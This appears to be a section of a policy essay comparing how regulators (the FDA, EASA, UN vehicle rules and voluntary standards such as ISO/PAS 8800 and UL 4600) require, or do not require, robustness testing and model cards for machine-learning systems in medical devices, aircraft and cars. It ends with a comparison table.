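The FDA decides whether most diagnostic software may be sold in the United States. Its January 2025 draft guidance is the only document from a product regulator discussed here that includes any example model cards. It has two, one on its own and one inside a sample public summary. Both have room for known failure modes and for inputs that don't match what the device expects, but they do not call for perturbation tests.

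The model card in the FDA's draft guidance is optional, as is everything else in the draft that the law does not already require. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. Even a final version would not bind companies, which could use another approach if it satisfies the law. The FDA therefore suggests a format but does not generally require companies to include robustness results in it. The EU, by contrast, requires robustness results but has no agreed format for reporting them.

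The FDA can still ask for such results in a particular case. It says it will decide what specific testing is needed based on risk, and it encourages companies to discuss their plans before they apply. A reviewer who doubts that a classifier will work on older scanners can request data from them. A good robustness report would probably save time at this point, even though no general rule requires one.

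Reviewers often judge whether a device's results are good enough by comparing it with an older device. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. An AI device can be equivalent to a device without AI if, among other conditions, both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the older device never had a blur test, the comparison provides no limit for the new device's blur results, and the reviewer has to judge those results without one.

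The FDA publishes a summary of each successful 510(k) application, so American medicine gives outsiders the best chance of seeing a model card. But the summaries have often contained little. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the public documents for 130 AI devices that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2020. The documents reported no evaluation at more than one site for 93 devices, and they omitted the number of patients or images in the test for 59. They reported results for demographic subgroups for only 17.

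These figures cover only what companies disclosed publicly, and the FDA may have received results from several hospitals that never appeared in the summaries. The figures also predate the draft guidance, which recommends more disclosure. But a hospital deciding whether to buy one of those devices had only the public summary, which in most cases did not show whether the device had worked anywhere else. A separate rule, which ends this month, requires a card for predictive tools in health records, but it does not govern FDA clearance.

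### Aircraft

Aviation has the most detailed robustness requirements of the fields covered here, at least on paper. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft, and its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for "learning assurance", the evidence that a trained model will do what its designers intended. An applicant for certification has to examine three things that a model card would usually put under one heading.

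The first is the stability of the training procedure. If small changes to the training data would have produced a very different model, the applicant needs to know. The next is the stability of the trained model, which the paper expresses roughly as follows:

if ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < *δ*, then ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < *ε*

Here *x* is an ordinary input, *x*′ is a slightly disturbed version of it, and *f* is the model. For a camera system that locates the runway, *δ* could be the amount of sensor noise expected in normal flight and *ε* an error of three metres in the runway's position. Finally, the applicant tests robustness in adverse conditions, such as unusual inputs at the edge of the operating conditions. One example is an image of a snow-covered runway with a low sun behind it.

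EASA asks for evidence of stability and robustness twice, once for the trained model and once for the version installed on the aircraft's hardware. This addresses the problem that a compressed model can score differently from the original, which also affects signed test results.

The paper gives no general values for *δ* and *ε*, so the applicant has to propose them and convince EASA. The existing numerical limits apply to the aircraft's systems. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which EASA interprets in its guidance as less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours. No set of runway images can provide that evidence, so the applicant has to limit the consequences of a wrong answer, for example with an independent instrument that can override the camera.

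A concept paper is not law, but in November 2025 EASA took the first formal step towards rules by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of meeting them. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. Under the July amendment to the AI Act, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts many of its aviation rules on AI safety components.

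The aviation industry has been writing its own standard in parallel, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. A joint group from SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop aviation standards in America and Europe, is working on a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Like most aviation software standards, it covers how engineers should work and what evidence they should keep. It would make a robustness report a recognised part of a certification application, but would not set the results the report must show.

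Very little of this evidence becomes public. EASA publishes a data sheet for each type of aircraft it certifies, but neither the agency nor the applicant publishes the test results behind the certificate. Airlines can ask the manufacturer for them, but passengers can't.

### Cars

The EU relies on UN Regulation No. 152 for emergency brakes in cars and light vans. A national authority approves the vehicle type after track tests with a dummy pedestrian crossing the road. At up to 40 km/h, the car must stop before it hits the dummy. At 60 km/h, it is allowed to hit the dummy at up to 35 km/h.

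The regulation has a section on "robustness" but uses the word differently. Its tests measure whether the car can repeat its performance under unchanged conditions. The tester runs each test twice and may repeat it once if one run fails. The car passes a test if it succeeds in two runs. No more than 10% of all pedestrian runs may fail.

The conditions on the track are also easy. The light must be above 2,000 lux, which is ordinary daylight, and the tester avoids driving towards a low sun. The American standard that carmakers will have to meet later includes tests with pedestrians in near darkness, at no more than 0.2 lux, with only the headlights on. A detector like those in the drone study, which found nobody at dusk, could do well in the European test and would very likely fail the American one.

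Even in daylight, the track tests provide less evidence of reliability than the pass mark suggests. By the 3/*n* rule, thirty successful runs in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, and runs with the same car, track and dummy are hardly independent. A robustness report based on thousands of images would therefore be a useful addition. The manufacturer must give the authority confidential documents explaining how it has made the electronics safe. These could include the detector's results in fog and darkness, but the regulation does not require them.

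Rules for automated driving come closer to requiring robustness tests. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. If weather or light reduces the distance at which the sensors can sense objects, the system must detect this and compensate, for instance by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. The manufacturer has to describe its method, and the authority assesses it. A robustness curve for fog would be good evidence for that assessment. For more highly automated vehicles, UN working groups have drafted rules that combine tests with an audit of the manufacturer and a safety case.

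Two voluntary standards cover the model itself in more detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles. It extends the industry's existing standards on faulty electronics and on hazards that arise without a fault, and it lists robustness among the properties engineers should consider. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must develop into a full standard or withdraw within six years. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case and lists many hazards the case should address. It deliberately sets no pass or fail criteria for performance.

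A carmaker can follow both standards and still choose its own limit for missed pedestrians in fog, but it must defend that limit in writing, which the track test does not require. It can also ignore both standards without losing approval in Europe or the United States.

### Approvals that cite a model card

The best evidence for the fifth premise would be an approval in which an official relied on a model card or a table of perturbation results. No such case seems to be well documented in any of these fields.

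That is weaker evidence against the premise than it sounds. EASA, the vehicle authorities and Europe's notified bodies keep most of an application confidential, so an official could have refused a detector because of its results in fog without the public knowing. A first example is most likely to appear in the FDA's public summaries. If companies follow the draft guidance, a researcher could count how many summaries contain a card and how many of those cards mention blur, noise or a second scanner. Even then, a card in the summary would show that the FDA had received the information, but not necessarily that the information had affected the decision.

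| Regime | Who decides | Main documents | Are robustness results required? | Is there a pass mark? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, diagnostic software, from August 2028 | Usually a notified body | Technical file, instructions for use | Yes, but the provider chooses the tests | No | Not the technical file |
| EU AI Act, detector at a crossing, from December 2027 | The provider | The same | Yes, but the provider chooses the tests | No | Not the technical file |
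| FDA, diagnostic software | The FDA | Application, optional model card | Not in general; the FDA can ask for them | No fixed one; often a comparison with an existing device | A summary |
| EASA, aircraft | EASA | The applicant's certification evidence | Yes, in its guidance on machine learning | For the aircraft's systems, not for the model | A data sheet without test results |
| UN rules, emergency brakes | A national approval authority | Track tests, confidential safety documents | Only repeated track tests | Yes, for the whole car | Little beyond the approval |
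| US standard, emergency brakes, not yet in force | The carmaker certifies; NHTSA checks afterwards | Track tests | Only track tests, including some in darkness | Yes, for the whole car | The standard and some of NHTSA's own test results |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Nobody has to approve | Safety case | As part of the argument, if the company adopts the standard | No | Whatever the company publishes |
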